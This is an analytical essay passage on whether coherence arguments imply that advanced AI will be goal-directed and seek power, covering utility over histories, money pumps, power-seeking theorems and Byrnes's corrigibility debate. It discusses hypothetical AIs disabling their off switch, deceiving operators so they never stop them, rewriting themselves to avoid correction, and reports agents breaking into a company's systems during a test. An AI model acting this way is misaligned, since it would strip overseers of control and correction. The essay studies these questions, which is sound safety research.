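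The same point applies to the common warning that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Suppose a function gives 1 to some complete histories and 0 to others, and a designer accidentally gives 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the mistake is not catastrophic. The warning is more convincing when the function misrepresents a general concept, such as human happiness, and the agent pursues that concept everywhere.

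Yudkowsky's argument can be read more modestly, as the claim that if we already know an agent is goal-directed, coherence gives us a reason to model it as maximising expected utility. Shah's objection doesn't apply to this claim, but on this reading the argument can't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed.

### The trader who values the trip

Suppose a trader pays $1 to go from A to B, $1 to go from B to C, and $1 to go from C back to A. If it cares only about where it is and how much money it has, it has wasted $3. But if it values each leg at $2, it has spent $3 on a journey it values at $6. It may also want to be in B at noon, in C at one o'clock and in A at two. These preferences don't conflict, because they concern different times. Grace gives the example of a trip to Paris and back, which ends where it began but needn't be a mistake.

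In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, defined coherence separately for preferences over states and preferences over histories. The trader is incoherent under the state definition but may be coherent under the history definition. Ngo concluded that Shah was broadly right, although he later added a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful.

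Ngo returned to the problem in a discussion with Eli Tyre, who doubts that utility functions are a good way to describe most agents. Tyre gives the example of binge eating, where a person may approve of the whole cycle while going through it. Ngo sees the difficulty as deciding what counts as an outcome. A series of decisions is hard to make sense of if outcomes are states, but if they are histories, any behaviour fits some utility function. He would prefer to talk about rewards, which designers define step by step from the start.

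One answer to Tyre treats a preference as something an agent uses while making up its mind. Suppose the agent is about to choose A but notices that it prefers B to A, then C to B, then A to C. It could keep switching forever without acting. It would do better to treat all three as equally good and spend its time looking for a fourth option. The eater doesn't get stuck because she eats between stages. This version of the argument explains why an agent shouldn't have circular preferences while deliberating, but it doesn't rule out any trip the agent enjoys.

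The blogger nostalgebraist raised a related doubt about what preferences range over. If they range over complete histories of the world, money pumps seem to make no sense, because they assume that an agent has the same preferences at each trade. Also, no one ever chooses between two complete lives specified in every detail.

An example about shirts partly answers this question. A man likes to wear green at weekends and red on weekdays, and he pays $1 to change shirts every Saturday and every Monday. He spends money regularly and gets what he wants. Now suppose he holds a ticket for a red shirt next Monday. For that day he prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. He swaps his ticket for a yellow one, swaps that for a green one, and pays $1 to have the red one back. Monday hasn't come yet, and he has the same ticket he started with and one dollar less.

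His preferences are about histories, but a trader has still exploited him. He cares about the trades only for the shirt and the money they lead to, so all histories with the same shirt on Monday and the same amount of money count as one outcome. If he enjoyed swapping tickets, he could be like the visitor to Paris. Money pumps can therefore work against utility over histories, but someone has to know which parts of the history the agent doesn't care about.

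### Would utility over states be enough?

Shah doubts that requiring utility to depend only on states of the world would repair the argument, unless the states are described very coarsely, in terms of features that people care about. A detailed state contains traces of the past, such as the robot's movement log, so a utility function could give 1 to final states with exactly the right log and 0 to all others. A robot maximising this function would still only twitch, even though its utility depends only on states.

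When utility depends on coarser states, some kinds of behaviour become more likely than others. Suppose an agent goes left or right and then presses one of two buttons. On the left both buttons lead to the same final state, while on the right they lead to two different ones. If we draw the three states' utilities independently from the same continuous distribution, the best state is on the right with probability 2/3, so most such agents go right, where they have more options.

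But there are four histories, two on each side, because pressing a different button makes a different history even when the button has no effect. If we assign random utilities to histories instead, the best one is on the right only half the time, so the tendency to keep options open disappears.

Alex Turner has proved much more general results of the first kind. For suitable distributions of reward functions, and for agents that care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, the best policies tend to lead to parts of the environment from which the agent can reach more final states. Such agents therefore typically seek power, although some reward functions still favour doing nothing. But developers don't draw reward functions at random, so anyone predicting how their systems will behave also has to consider how the developers choose and train them.

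### Builders, training and simplicity

Shah himself thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed systems, because they want results and will pay for a system that designs a working drug or wins a contract. He considers this more likely than he used to, because deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, now looks like a more promising route to general AI.

Training could also remove a tendency to go in circles. If developers grade an AI on later results, a strategy that uses resources going from A to B to C and back to A will score worse than one that doesn't. In principle the system could value the circle enough to keep going round, but training would work against that preference. A defender of the argument cites the attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test of their hacking ability, and says that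 agents with arbitrary preferences about each small decision would have been too disorganised to do it.

The attack is good evidence that training can produce agents that pursue a result through many steps, but weaker evidence that such agents care only about results. An agent that disliked breaking in, but cared more about what it could achieve by doing so, would have acted the same way. The attack does count against a critic who argued that such worries hardly apply to agents built from language models because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well.

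A planner can be useful without pursuing goals of its own. Google Maps, for example, finds a route but doesn't drive the car, and it has no reason to prevent its users from closing it. But it may make little difference who carries out a plan if people follow instructions they can't understand. Google Maps also works with a map that people gave it. A system that had to build its own understanding of the world would discover that resources are useful for almost any plan, although discovering this is different from wanting them.

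Grace argues that coherence still pushes agents towards goal-directed behaviour. This is a claim about a tendency, so a single counterexample, such as a twitching robot, doesn't refute it. One reply is that researchers first need to explain which agents are goal-directed in the worrying sense, rather than find a better argument for coherence, because every agent already counts as maximising some utility function.

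Simplicity may explain this. An arbitrary policy needs a separate instruction for every possible past. If an agent makes one yes-or-no observation at each step, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible sequences after 300 steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could build a machine that stored an unrelated response to each. Real agents have to compress their behaviour, and a few goals combined with a model of the world are an efficient way to do it. Shah likewise expects that a system with an explicit utility function would usually be goal-directed, because a function that someone can write down must be fairly simple.

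Simplicity doesn't always favour goals about results, though. A random number generator connected to a motor is simpler than any planner. Ngo points out that many people follow moral rules, which look very complicated when written as utility functions. "Don't lie" is a short instruction, but a utility function that subtracts a point for every lie in a history doesn't express it, because an agent with that function would tell one lie to prevent two others. A rule about what to do now may therefore be easier to learn than the utility function that fits it.

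Whether an advanced AI will seek power depends on which descriptions of behaviour are simple for that system and which behaviour its training rewards. Both are partly empirical matters and can differ between systems. Anyone who expects advanced AI to seek power needs a reason to think it will care about results, as well as an argument about what agents that care about results will do.

### Byrnes on agents that can be corrected

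Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks much depends on whether future systems will care only about the future state of the world, which he calls "pure consequentialism". (Hammond used "consequentialism" for separability, a different condition.) An agent that also cares how it reaches a result could value remaining open to correction.

Suppose an AI gives utility 1 to a future in which it finishes its project and 0 to one in which it doesn't, and there is a 20% chance that its operators will decide to stop it. If it leaves its off switch alone, its expected utility is 0.8. It disables the switch because it is then sure to finish, which raises its expected utility to 1.

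If we now subtract a penalty p from every history in which the AI disables the switch, disabling it is worth 1 − p, so the AI leaves it alone whenever p is greater than 0.2. The AI still works on the project and maximises expected utility. A bonus for having a working switch at the end would be less effective, because the AI could disable the switch, finish the project and then repair the switch. The penalty would still apply in that case, because the AI disabled the switch earlier in the history.

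In 2025 Byrnes and several commenters argued at length about this idea, and partly about what Yudkowsky believes. Byrnes had written that Yudkowsky and others expected pure consequentialism. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's arguments take an agent's preferences as given and don't require them to be about future states. Another said that Yudkowsky expects very intelligent AI to have utility over whole trajectories of the world. Byrnes still suspected that Yudkowsky hadn't fully worked out what this meant for the rest of his thinking, but he added a caveat and stopped making his original claim.

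Commenters also objected that Byrnes hadn't written down the utility function he had in mind. The penalty p shows why this objection is serious. Without touching the switch, the AI could get almost 1 by persuading its operators that the project is going well, so that they never want to stop it. Adding a penalty for deception would require defining deception, and other loopholes might remain. The necessary size of p also depends on how much finishing is worth. If finishing were worth 10 instead of 1, p would have to be more than 2. One commenter expects a function without such gaps to be complicated, and therefore unlikely to emerge from training.

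Using two utility functions doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose an AI pursues the project under one utility function and switches to another when its operators object. While it is using the first, it has a reason to rewrite itself so that it never switches.

Byrnes agreed that he hadn't supplied a concrete utility function and didn't claim to have solved the problem. He also thought that calling an AI a utility maximiser is uninformative unless we restrict the function. By the end, the two sides mostly agreed that advanced AI could care about more than future states, but they disagreed about how much this helps. An agent can prefer to stay correctable without thereby becoming exploitable, but someone still has to find a version of this preference that is simple enough to learn and strong enough to hold when the agent could gain a lot by resisting correction.

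### Looking for the path in a model's choices

To find out whether an existing system has such preferences, a researcher can ask a language model to choose between pairs of described outcomes, then fit a utility function to its answers. Some pairs must have the same result but different paths. If every option mentions only a result, such as "the report is finished" or "the report is unfinished", the answers can't show whether the model cares about the path, even if they are perfectly transitive.

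A better test would vary the path as well:

| | With the user's permission | Against the user's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Report finished | A | B |
| Report unfinished | C | D |

A model whose preferences depend only on whether the report gets finished will be indifferent between A and B, and will prefer B to C. If it prefers C to B, its choices can't fit a utility function over the result alone.

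The model might still care only about the future. If it ignored the user's instructions, it could lose the user's trust and the chance to finish other reports. To rule this out, the researcher would have to describe cases in which nobody ever finds out and nothing later depends on what happened. A model that still preferred C to B would seem to care about the path for its own sake.

A model's answers to questions may also differ from what it does. It could choose C in a questionnaire and do B when it has access to a computer and a deadline. Researchers can test this more thoroughly in software than in people, because they can copy a system and rerun it from the same point with different odds, instructions or rewards. Shah accepts that expected utility theory is no longer empty when we know what a system would do across such a range of situations, but he maintains that even this wouldn't show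 that the system was dangerous without further assumptions about what it values.
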